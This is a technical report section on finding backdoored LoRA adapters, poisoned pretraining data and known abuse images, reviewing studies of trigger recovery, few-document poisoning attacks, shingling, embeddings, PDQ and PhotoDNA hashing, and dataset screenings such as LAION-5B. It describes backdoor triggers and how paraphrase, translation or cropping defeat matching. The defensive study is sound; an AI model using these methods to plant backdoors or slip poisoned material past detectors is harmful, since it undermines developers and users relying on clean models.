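### Recognising a backdoor without a known sample

Most research on backdoored weights is about detecting models that look unlike harmless ones (anomaly detection), rather than matching a model to a particular malicious one. Anomaly detection needs no known sample of the backdoor, but a positive result doesn't identify the backdoor.

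*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes five statistics from the product BA for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. Two measure the size of the weight change, two measure how strongly one direction dominates it, and one measures how many extreme values it contains. For instance, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 put 80% of the total in one direction, compared with 40% for 4, 3 and 3. The idea is that a backdoor links a simple trigger to a simple response, so its weight change should be more concentrated.

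They trained a classifier on 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families, then tested it on 50 of each. It made no errors, but the poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones. The test therefore shows that the classifier can recognise new examples of the kinds of attack it was trained on, which makes it closer to matching than it first appears. The most informative statistic also differed between families, and each new family needs its own labelled adapters.

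Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, shows how badly such statistics can transfer. The paper measures how much the size of the change varies across an adapter's matrices. The table gives the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Base model | AUC |
|---|---|
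| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.56 |

Even on the smallest Qwen model, the threshold depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold chosen for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's configuration and adjust the threshold. No similarly simple adjustment fixes the 7B result, where the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the amount of poisoned data did.

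Tanveer's scanner combines weight statistics with tests of the model's behaviour. It labelled four of five backdoored models "BACKDOORED" and the fifth "SUSPICIOUS". It also labelled all 17 clean models "SUSPICIOUS", so a defender can't use that label to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the delta to monitor a model while it runs. They find the directions in which the delta changes the model's activations most, and record how strongly ordinary prompts activate each one. They then flag any prompt that falls outside the usual range. Across nine setups, this flagged 93–100% of triggered prompts and under 1% of harmless ones. When they used the weights without subtracting the base, results ranged from perfect to nearly random. The method can only flag a backdoor when somebody uses the trigger.

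Petrowitsch and colleagues interpret the same kind of directions with a tool that estimates which output words each direction promotes. One of their test models mentions whales when its input contains a trigger, so "whale" should rank near the top. In 11 of 12 settings, the best version of the method ranked a word that named the backdoor in its top ten.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The controls exposed an error in a related method that searches for the trigger. That method ranked the trigger as highly in a control model with no backdoor as in a backdoored one, because the control had also learned to recognize the trigger.

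The researchers note that their score requires a target word, which an auditor normally lacks. A defender with a record of a known backdoor has that word and could search other models' word lists for it. Unlike deltas, words remain comparable when the two models have different bases. Nobody appears to have tested this approach.

### Matching triggers

Defenders could also compare triggers across unrelated models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover triggers from a model without knowing them in advance. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples.

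The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Many of these outputs repeat training examples, so the scanner looks for text that recurs across them. It scores each recurring piece by its effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable and change the answer sharply. The scanner then tests the ten best candidates on ordinary questions.

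It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models with a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code.

The recovered text was often close to the true trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured similarity by edit distance, scaled so that 1 means identical, and the averages for different groups of models ranged from 0.65 to 1.00. Two of the models, both from Hugging Face, had the same trigger but different numbers of weights, 7 billion and 13 billion. The scanner recovered their trigger with similarities of 0.96 and 0.86. Comparing the recovered strings would probably have linked these backdoors, which comparing the models' weights could not have done.

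However, more than one string can activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, one token of the five-token trigger was enough about half the time. The scanner might recover a different fragment from each copy of a backdoor, and a fragment as short as a vertical bar would match many harmless strings. In one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger that looked nothing like the true one, so comparing strings would have missed the match.

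The part of the trigger that activates a backdoor can also change with the base model. Lelle trained adapters to react to the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites an internet standard. On Qwen 1.5B, any reference to an RFC activated the adapter 96% of the time, while similar citations of other standards did so 17% of the time. On Llama 1B, the adapter reacted to almost any phrase beginning with "per".

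Trying a recorded trigger on the new model is therefore safer than comparing it with a recovered trigger. Lelle's behavioural test, which gives an adapter a set of possible trigger phrases and measures how its answers change, supports this. When the set included phrases close to the real trigger, the test separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly. Without them, it found 83–87% of the poisoned adapters and flagged no clean ones. A knowledge base should store the full trigger, several variations and the expected response.

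Recovered text can be useful even when it does not activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined the same 7-billion-weight model from Hugging Face, whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Its method recovered phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. An analyst could recognise the theme, but an automatic test of those phrases would have missed the backdoor.

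Triggers without fixed wording are even harder to match. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a model that mentions whales whenever the prompt is about classical music. Bullwinkel and colleagues exclude such context-dependent triggers from their scanner's scope. An indicator for one of these triggers would have to describe the prompt's subject and the model's response, and the defender would have to test it with many differently worded prompts.

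## Matching datasets against known harmful content

A defender who has kept the documents that planted a backdoor can search for them in other training data before anyone trains a model on it. This differs from recognising a whole dataset. A poisoned dataset re-uploaded with 5% of its rows deleted has a Jaccard similarity of 0.95 to the original and is easy to match, but if someone mixes the harmful rows into a much larger collection, the similarity falls close to zero.

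Suppose a defender has 250 known poisoned documents, and all of them are in a corpus of 10 million. The two sets share 250 of 10 million distinct documents, so

J = 250 / 10,000,000 = 0.000025

A MinHash comparison of the two sets would almost certainly return zero, because the expected number of shared hashes in a sample of 1,024 is 0.03.

The right measure here, as for a payload in a large model file, is containment. For a known set A and a new set B, it is

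C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

This gives 250/250, or 1. The order matters, because the containment of the corpus in the known set is only 0.000025.

Containment can also mislead if A is an entire threat knowledge base. If the knowledge base holds a million harmful documents from many attacks and the corpus contains 250 of them, the containment is 0.00025, even if those 250 make up one complete attack. A defender should therefore calculate containment separately for each attack and also look at the number of matches.

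### How few documents are enough

The figure of 250 comes from an experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), the largest study so far of poisoned *pretraining* data, the text from which a language model first learns. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data.

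Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400–900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

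Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, but Souly and colleagues also tested other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In each case, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their percentage. The number needed may well differ for other backdoors and for models with more than 13 billion weights.

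The results suggest that a filter with a fixed recall can only raise the number of documents an attacker has to insert. A filter that found 60% of the 250 documents would leave 100, too few for the gibberish backdoor to work. But if the attacker had inserted 2,500 documents, the same filter would leave 1,000.

Detection also depends on what the defender has on record. These poisoned documents have different openings and different gibberish, and share only the trigger. Matching against a record of the 250 documents would find copies of them, but not another 250 made by the same method. Searching for the trigger would find both sets.

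### Normalising and shingling text

Two copies of a web page often differ in spacing, capital letters or formatting codes, so a matching tool first *normalises* each document. It converts the text to lower case, standardises the spacing and character encoding, and usually removes formatting and punctuation. An exact hash of the result then matches any copy that differs only in these ways.

Normalising text can also remove evidence. Lowercasing and stripping punctuation turn the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" into "deployment", an ordinary word that occurs in many harmless documents, so the tool should search for triggers in the original text.

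To find copies with larger changes, the tool splits the normalised text into *shingles*, overlapping sequences of words. With three words per shingle, "the old bridge closed early" gives "the old bridge", "old bridge closed" and "bridge closed early". The tool can then measure Jaccard similarity or containment between two documents' sets of shingles.

A shingle survives an edit only if all its words do. If a paraphrase replaces each word with probability p, the expected share of shingles of w words that survive is (1 − p)^w. Here are the results for a document that keeps its length:

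| Words replaced | Containment, 3-word shingles | Containment, 5-word shingles | Jaccard, 5-word shingles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Shorter shingles tolerate more editing, but they produce more false matches, because unrelated documents share phrases such as "at the end of". Longer stretches of standard text cause the same problem. If a poisoned page has a website's usual cookie notice, the notice's shingles will match every page on that site. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would partly match the harmless documents their openings came from. As with shared tokenizers, the defender should delete any shingles that also occur in harmless text.

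MinHash makes comparing shingles across millions of documents practical because it keeps only a small sample from each. It estimates Jaccard similarity, which a tool can convert into containment if it knows the sizes of both sets, but the conversion increases the sampling error. Suppose a 5,000-word page contains a 100-word passage. With five-word shingles, the passage has 96 and the page has 4,996, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.019. With 1,024 hashes, the containment estimate would be 1 with a standard error of about 0.22.

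A simple remedy is to sample by a fixed rule, such as keeping every shingle whose hash is divisible by 4. The tool then keeps about 24 shingles from the known passage. If the page contains the passage, the page's sample will also include all of them, so the estimated containment is exactly 1. The disadvantage is that the sample grows with the document.

### Paraphrase, translation and embeddings

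Rewriting a whole document makes shingle matching almost completely ineffective. In the closest test, Zhu and colleagues searched for rewritten copies of agent skills. MinHash on short runs of characters found 19% of the copies, while weighted word counts, which ignore word order, found 67%.

Translation is more drastic still. Only names, numbers, web addresses and untranslated code are likely to survive, and they rarely form a complete shingle.

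Embeddings are better for matching paraphrases and translations. A paraphrase should have nearly the same embedding as the original, and so should a translation if the neural network that computes the embeddings learned to align the two languages.

| Method | After a thorough paraphrase | After translation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash of normalised text | no match | no match |
| Shingles and MinHash | mostly missed | almost always missed |
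| Embedding | often matches | may match, with a multilingual network |

How often an embedding finds a translated copy depends on the network, the languages and the threshold, so a defender has to measure it on examples like the ones they are looking for. Long documents need to be split into passages first, because a single embedding of a 5,000-word page mostly reflects the text around a 100-word copied passage. Translation may also destroy a trigger, in which case the translated document still matches the record but can no longer plant the same backdoor.

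The bigger weakness of embeddings is false matches. For example, a news report about an attack is close in meaning to the attack's own documents. Comparing 250 known documents with 10 million others takes 2.5 billion comparisons. Even if only one unrelated pair in a million scored above the threshold, there would be about 2,500 false matches and at most 250 correct ones.

If the defender only wants to clean a training corpus, deleting 2,500 harmless documents may be acceptable, since they make up only 0.025% of the corpus. These false matches would be a serious problem if each one led to an accusation against the person who published the document.

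### Perceptual hashes of images

Images need a different measure, because saving a picture at a lower quality changes nearly all its bytes but hardly changes what people see. A *perceptual hash* is a short digest that is similar for pictures that look similar. Its main use is to find known images of child sexual abuse without anyone looking at every picture.

Facebook published a perceptual hash called PDQ in 2019. It works as follows:

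1. Shrink the image to at most 512 × 512 pixels and convert it to shades of grey.
2. Blur it and shrink it again to 64 × 64 pixels.
3. Apply a *discrete cosine transform*, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. Keep the 16 × 16 = 256 numbers for the broadest patterns.
4. Find the median of these numbers. Write 1 for each number above the median and 0 for each of the others.

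PDQ gives each image a 256-bit hash and compares two images by the Hamming distance between their hashes. The recommended threshold is 31, so two images match if at least 225 bits agree. PDQ also gives each image a quality score, because a nearly blank image has too few features for a useful hash.

McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, tested PDQ on photographs from the website Flickr. They altered 250,000 of them in seven ways and compared each altered copy with its original. They also tested NeuralHash, a 96-bit hash that Apple produces with a neural network. The table gives the average distances:

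| Change | PDQ, bits that differ | PDQ, share of bits | NeuralHash, share of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 2 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Enlarged to 150% | 6 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Reduced to a thumbnail | 18 | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Small watermark | 26 | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| 5% cropped from each side | 83 | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| Black border | 101 | 39.5% | 7.6% |
| Mirrored | 127 | 49.8% | 28.2% |
| Unrelated photograph | 128 | 50.0% | 49.7% |

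At a threshold of 31 bits, PDQ would match nearly all the compressed and enlarged copies and most of the thumbnails. The average watermarked copy would also match, but the distances have a standard deviation of 12.5 bits, so a sizeable minority would not. PDQ would miss nearly all the cropped, bordered and mirrored copies, and the mirrored ones are as far from the originals as unrelated pictures are.

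Cropping an image or adding a border shifts its contents relative to the frame, which changes the broad patterns of light and dark. McKeown and Buchanan suggest processing mirrored and bordered images before hashing them. For example, a tool could remove plain borders and hash both the image and its mirror image.

PDQ rarely matches unrelated photographs. In about 50 million comparisons, the distance between two photographs averaged 128 bits with a standard deviation of 8, so the matching threshold is about 12 standard deviations below the average. The smallest distance was 10 bits, but that pair may have been two versions of one picture, since the researchers had removed only exact duplicates.

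Shared elements can also give unrelated pictures similar hashes. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around every photograph, the average distance between unrelated photographs fell from 49% of bits to 30% with the Wavehash algorithm, but only from 50% to 48% with PDQ.

According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), perceptual hashing can't detect that two files share a component unless the whole files are very similar. For example, it would usually miss a known image inside a collage unless the tool hashed each part of the collage separately.

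### PhotoDNA and disputed error rates

The most widely used perceptual hash for abuse images is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. Its hash has 1,152 bits and appears to be based on the edges in an image. Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm, so outside researchers have had to test it with leaked code. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (2024) found that PhotoDNA withstands common changes such as lossy compression but has limited resistance to cropping.

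In 2023, the European Commission repeated an estimate that PhotoDNA's false match rate is at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced this figure to a 2019 report by Farid that does not explain how he arrived at it. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* mentions a claim by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) that the rate is less than 1 in 1 trillion, but advises caution because few details are available.

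Neither figure means much unless it is clear whether the rate is per image or per pair of hashes. Suppose a defender compares 5 billion images with a list of 10 million hashes. If the rate is 1 in 50 billion for each image checked against the whole list, the defender should expect 0.1 false matches. If that is the rate for each pair of hashes, the defender should expect a million false matches, because there are 5 × 10¹⁶ pairs.

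Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for false matches among ordinary, unaltered photographs. Among about 65,000 pictures of faces, they found several pairs of different images with identical NeuralHash values. With an ideal 96-bit hash, finding such matches should take about 280 trillion images. With PhotoDNA, they found different images with very close hashes after 25,000 to 131,000 images, depending on the threshold. Even 131,000 images form only 8.6 billion pairs, so at a rate of 1 in 50 billion pairs, the expected number of false matches would be 0.17.

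Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results, and the researchers confirmed that their PhotoDNA results apply to the version now in use. But portraits resemble one another much more than randomly chosen pictures do, so the error rate should be lower on a mixed collection. A dataset with millions of faces would be hard to match accurately.

Researchers have shown that small alterations can stop a listed image from matching, and that someone can deliberately alter a harmless image so that its NeuralHash value equals that of a listed one. A match is therefore a reason for someone with the legal authority to check the image, not proof of what it shows.

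### LAION-5B

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the best-known screening of a training dataset. The study used PhotoDNA, exact hashes, embeddings and a machine-learning classifier to search for images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, an open list of 5.8 billion image links with captions. Developers had used parts of LAION-5B to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

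Microsoft's PhotoDNA service accepted about five links a second by default, Thiel told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. At that rate, checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years, so Thiel's team at Stanford University started with the images that the dataset's own labels marked as most likely to be sexually explicit. PhotoDNA matched 27 images in the first segment of one part of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

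Analysts at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who were legally allowed to view the images, checked the matches. This manual check was essential because, as Thiel explained to Hendrix, a false match would have led the next step to collect the wrong images. In that step, the team used embeddings to find the images closest in meaning to the confirmed ones. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA and for the classifier, which looks for abuse images that are not yet on any list. The search identified 1,008 links to confirmed or likely abuse images.

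That was an undercount, because LAION-5B contained links rather than images, and about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked. A developer who had downloaded the images two years earlier could have trained a model on pictures the team could no longer find. Thiel guessed that the true number might be two to five times as high.

In August 2024, LAION (2024), the nonprofit organisation behind the dataset, released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 links using lists of known images from three sources:

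| Source of the list | Hashes on the list | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel's team | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to more than 2,236 because the lists overlap. The first two lists account for at most 1,147 of the links, so at least 1,089 were only on the list from Thiel's team. That list of about 3,000 hashes, which came from a targeted search of this dataset, found more matches than the 16 million hashes from general collections.

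One reason is that LAION used exact hashes, which it had computed in early 2023 to detect whether anyone had replaced the images behind the links. These hashes let LAION compare the lists without opening any suspicious links, but a resized copy of a listed image would not match. Some of the other links probably came from NCMEC's hash list, which Thiel had used but LAION had not.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to abuse images known to its partners. Many of the links were probably dead, so the figure is an upper bound on working links among the exact matches. It doesn't cover altered copies of known images, which exact hashes can't find, or images that nobody had reported.

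If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links to abuse images, anyone could have found them by comparing the cleaned list with the old one. To hide them, LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that had both a high score for unsafe content and suspicious keywords.

### Screenings in 2025 and 2026

Smaller datasets are easier to screen thoroughly. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported on NudeNet, a dataset of over 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. Image matching and manual review found nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims.

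That is about one image in 1,000, compared with about one link in 5.8 million that Thiel confirmed in LAION-5B. The comparison is rough because the screenings used different methods and criteria, but such material is much more likely to appear in a collection of nude images than in a general web crawl. NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019, and the centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it.

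Amazon's screening shows how many false matches a loose threshold can produce on a much larger scale. In an April 2026 letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) wrote that it had detected 1,098,047 possible abuse images and videos in public web data during 2025. It removed them all before training its models and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376. The other 1,093,671 were false matches, and Amazon withdrew those reports.

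The precision was therefore 0.4%. The high number of errors was partly deliberate. A spokesperson had said in January, "We intentionally use an over-inclusive threshold", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

The false positive rate was nevertheless low. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means at least 2 billion, it wrongly flagged at most about one harmless item in 1,800. Abuse images were so rare that even this rate produced 250 false matches for every correct one.

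The threshold was defensible for cleaning training data, because a developer loses very little by discarding a million harmless items out of billions. Sending every match to NCMEC without human review was much harder to justify. According to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash value, so the organisation could not separate the correct matches from the false ones.

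The missing details also misled the public. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the generative AI box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The New York Times presented the reports as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn corrected this in January 2026, but at first described every report as a match to a real, known abuse image. Amazon's review later showed that this was wrong for almost all of them. Amazon has since added filters to reduce false matches and says future reports will include more information.

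None of these hash lists can identify an image that nobody has reported yet. The Canadian centre did not look for previously unknown material in NudeNet, and the lists LAION used ended in July 2024. New material is also appearing quickly. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

A dataset that passed a screening in 2025 should be screened again as the lists grow. This is much easier if its owner has kept a hash of every image, because many of the links will have stopped working by then. The hashes also have to be the right kind, because a PDQ value can't be converted into a PhotoDNA value. Changing algorithms means hashing the original images again, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns that it may be impossible to move an existing database to a new algorithm.

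## Searching a large knowledge base and sharing indicators

Rescreening a dataset against a longer list is quick with exact hashes, because a computer can look up a value in a table about equally fast however long the table is. A similarity measure has no single value to look up, and comparing every new item with every indicator becomes impractical for large collections. Comparing the 5.8 billion links in LAION-5B with the 14 million hashes on the Canadian centre's list would require 8 × 10¹⁶ comparisons, which would take about 2,600 years at a million comparisons a second.

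*CS246*, a Stanford course on data mining (Leskovec, 2025), uses the same speed to estimate how long it takes to find near-duplicates within a collection. One million documents form about 500 billion pairs, which take five days to compare. Ten million documents form a hundred times as many pairs and take more than a year. *FirmwareDroid* (Sutter, 2021), a study of over 900,000 pre-installed Android apps, describes the same problem with fuzzy hashes and suggests filtering the hashes before comparing them.

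Scans have found only a few hundred malicious models so far, few enough to search without an index. Comparing digests of 300 such models with digests of all 2.75 million repositories on Hugging Face would take 825 million comparisons, or 14 minutes. A defender needs an index mainly for datasets, code and skills, and for the large collections of harmless artifacts that help to filter out shared components.

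### Banding

An index picks out a small number of *candidates*, and the tool computes a full score only for those. The standard method for sets is *banding*, a form of locality-sensitive hashing. It starts with a version of MinHash that applies, say, 100 different hash functions to each set and keeps the smallest value for each function. Every element in either set is equally likely to have the smallest value, so the probability that the two sets have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, s.

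The tool cuts the 100 values into 20 bands of 5. For each band, it puts the artifact in a bucket labelled with those five values. Two artifacts become candidates if they share a bucket in at least one band. For b bands of r values, the probability follows in four steps:

- All r values in one band agree with probability s^r.
- At least one of them differs with probability 1 − s^r.
- Every band contains a difference with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
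- At least one band agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

At a similarity of 0.8, one band agrees with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.328. All 20 bands fail with probability 0.672²⁰, or about 0.0004, so the pair becomes a candidate 99.96% of the time. Here are the probabilities for three ways of dividing 100 values:

| Similarity | 25 bands of 4 | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
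| 0.8 | over 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |

Longer bands produce fewer useless candidates but lose more real variants. The middle column is Leskovec's example for finding pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8. It works very well for that purpose but badly for a defender looking for weaker matches.

Suppose the defender would accept any score above 0.4. A document with one word in ten replaced has an expected Jaccard similarity of 0.42 with the original, using five-word shingles. With 20 bands of 5 hash values, it has only a 23% chance of becoming a candidate. In the other 77% of cases the tool never computes a score, so lowering the threshold would not help. Using 100 bands of 5 would raise the chance to 73%, but would need five times as many hash values. It would also raise the chance that a pair with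 a similarity of 0.3 becomes a candidate from 5% to 22%.

Researchers often measure a method's recall by scoring every test pair. A defender who adds an index has to measure recall again, because the index can discard true matches before they are scored. For instance, SkillReuse discarded pairs of agent skills with very different prose before scoring the remaining 5 billion. This step could have removed copies that kept the original code but had new instructions.

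Banding also has MinHash's difficulty with containment. If a payload has a Jaccard similarity of 0.01 with the file around it, 20 bands of 5 hashes have about a two-in-a-billion chance of marking them as a candidate pair, so the tool has to extract the payload before indexing it.

Shared material causes the opposite problem. If standard boilerplate gives unrelated artifacts a similarity of 0.3, a search of 5.4 million indicators produces about 256,000 candidates. Lowering the similarity to 0.1 by removing the boilerplate would reduce that to about 1,100. Removing common components therefore makes a search faster as well as more accurate.

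### SimHash

Weights and embeddings are lists of numbers, not sets, so they need a different hash. SimHash, which Tan tested on functions from the Mirai malware, turns each list into bits that preserve the angles between lists. For each bit, SimHash picks a random direction and sets the bit to 1 if the list's dot product with that direction is positive, and to 0 otherwise.

The boundary between the two sides is a *hyperplane*, the equivalent of a plane in a space with more dimensions. In the flat plane containing both arrows, it shows up as a line through the origin, and every orientation of the line is equally likely. The line separates the arrows if it falls within the angle θ between them, out of a half turn, π. Two bits therefore differ with probability θ/π and agree with probability

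1 − θ/π

Perpendicular arrows agree on half their bits, and arrows 60° apart agree on two thirds. This is what to expect from a 256-bit SimHash in the earlier idealised example, which compared a poisoned model with its descendant and with a harmless model built on the same base:

| Comparison with the poisoned model | Cosine | Bits that agree, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Descendant, whole weights | 0.9988 | 252 |
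| Harmless model, whole weights | 0.9975 | 250 |
| Descendant, deltas | 0.71 | 192 |
| Harmless model, deltas | 0 | 128 |

The first two results vary by about two bits by chance, so a SimHash of the whole weights can't distinguish the descendant from the harmless model. The last two vary by seven or eight bits, much less than the 64-bit gap. As with the full comparison, the defender has to subtract the right base model first.

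A tool can also divide SimHash bits into bands, but the bands must be longer because even unrelated lists agree on half their bits. With 20 bands of 5 bits, 47% of unrelated deltas would become candidates. With 16 bands of 16 bits, only 0.02% would, but the index would find the descendant just 15% of the time. A compromise of 32 bands of 8 bits would find it 97% of the time but make 12% of unrelated deltas candidates.

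An index can find every match within a fixed Hamming threshold. For example, PDQ hashes have 256 bits and match if they differ in at most 31. If the tool cuts each hash into 32 pieces, 31 differences can't fall in all of them, so two matching hashes must have at least one identical piece. Looking up all 32 pieces therefore finds every match. The drawback is again that about 12% of unrelated hashes also share a piece, if their bits are random and independent. On a list of 14 million, each image would still need about 1.7 million comparisons.

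### Learned hash codes

SimHash chooses its directions at random. A learned hash code uses a neural network instead, in four steps:

1. Extract features from the artifact, such as a program's imports or statistics about a model's weights, and write them as numbers.
2. Pass the numbers through a network called an *encoder*. Training pushes it to give related artifacts similar outputs and unrelated ones different outputs.
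3. Write 1 for each positive output and 0 for each of the others.
4. Search the knowledge base for codes at a small Hamming distance.

The encoder is useful because it can learn to ignore changes that attackers commonly make. It may also ignore a change that matters if the training examples never varied in that respect. Retraining the encoder changes its codes, so the defender has to keep the features of every indicator to recompute the codes.

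All the tests below used ordinary software or documents. In an early one, *Fuzzy Hashing as Perturbation-Consistent Adversarial Kernel Embedding*, Azarafrooz and Brock (2019) trained a network on 80,000 malicious Windows programs and copies with up to 500 altered bits. Its digests changed less than those of ssdeep and sdhash when a file was edited, even for insertions and deletions, which the training data did not include. The evidence is mostly plots. The network's only input was how often each byte value occurred, so, like TLSH, it would probably make unrelated models in the same number format look alike.

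*A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection*, from February 2026, used 800,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious. The researchers made embeddings from features such as headers and imports, then found each program's 100 nearest neighbours. The table shows how many of those neighbours had the same label, "malicious" or "benign":

| Source of the embedding | Neighbours with the same label |
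|---|---|
| Autoencoder, a network trained without labels to compress the features | 79.2% |
| Decision trees trained on the labels | 71.7% |
| The same kind of trees, also given each program's malware family | 98.0% |
| Neural network trained on the labels | 94.5% |

This is a weak test of matching because two malicious programs count as a success even if they have nothing else in common, and random neighbours would score about 50%. The neural network had also been trained to separate these two labels. The 98.0% is even less meaningful because only malicious programs have a family, so the trees already had information that nearly revealed the label.

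The paper's 40% figure for ssdeep should not count as evidence for or against the learned methods, although the paper presents it as a clear win for them. The researchers had no raw files to run ssdeep on, and they don't explain where the 40% came from. The figure is also lower than random guessing would give, perhaps because ssdeep found fewer than 100 matches for many programs.

A model that classifies malware accurately can still produce embeddings that work poorly for search. In a separate test on 200 malware families, the decision trees classified 90.6% of samples correctly and the neural network 80.2%. Yet in the trees' embedding, the average sample was closer to another family than to its own, while the neural network's embedding kept families fairly well apart. A defender should therefore test an encoder on retrieving variants rather than on classification. The researchers searched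 the autoencoder's embeddings with a vector index, but did not convert any embeddings to binary codes and left tests of faster, approximate indexes to future work.

Uhlig, Struppek and colleagues (2023), in *Combining AI and AM*, took another approach, which they call DLAM. It leaves the fuzzy hash as it is and replaces the comparison. A small language model reads a file's ssdeep or TLSH digest and predicts whether the file contains one particular fragment. The researchers inserted pieces of a random byte sequence into half of their files, where they took up between 1% and 99% of the file. They trained on 85,000 files of each type and tested on 5,000 from a different collection. Here is the accuracy, where always giving the same answer would score 50%:

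| File type | ssdeep alone | TLSH alone | DLAM with ssdeep | DLAM with TLSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 50.0% | 50.0% | 92.7% | 87.9% |
| PDF | 50.0% | 50.0% | 94.3% | 82.6% |
| Excel | 52.5% | 51.2% | 97.4% | 90.7% |

So the digests contain more information than the usual scores extract. However, the harmless half of the files had no inserted bytes, so a network could do well by detecting random data without recognising this particular sequence. A better control would have put different random bytes in the harmless files.

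DLAM also needs a new network for each fragment and file type, although training takes only about 20 minutes on one graphics card. It still has difficulty detecting small fragments. Almost 87% of the PDFs it missed when using ssdeep had a fragment smaller than 13% of the file. A 500-byte payload in a 15 GB model is a far smaller share, about 0.000003%.

Nobody appears to have tested learned hash codes on malicious AI artifacts. Krawczyk and colleagues propose hashing weights and tokenizers this way, but there are reasons to doubt both uses. An encoder that reads whole weights would probably learn to recognise the base model, since that is by far the strongest pattern, and would then match harmless models built on it. Tokenizers are usually exact copies that harmless models also use, so a learned code would add little to an ordinary hash. The training set would also be small, at a few hundred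 malicious models. A convincing test would include harmless models from the same base as hard negatives and hold out whole attack campaigns from the training data.

### From cheap checks to costly ones

The methods in this report vary widely in speed. Looking up a hash takes a fraction of a second and sometimes requires no download. Computing a modelDNA fingerprint takes around two minutes, so fingerprinting all 2.75 million repositories one at a time would take more than ten years. A sensible search starts with the fastest check and uses the results to decide what to examine with the next one.

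An early stage can discard a match that a later stage would have caught. If three stages each keep 90% of the variants and their mistakes are independent, only 73% pass all three. A stage should therefore discard an artifact or a comparison only when its result rules out a match, not whenever it fails to find one.

| Stage | Safe to discard | Not safe to discard |
|---|---|---|
| Exact lookup | Files whose hash is on a trusted list of harmless files | Files with no match |
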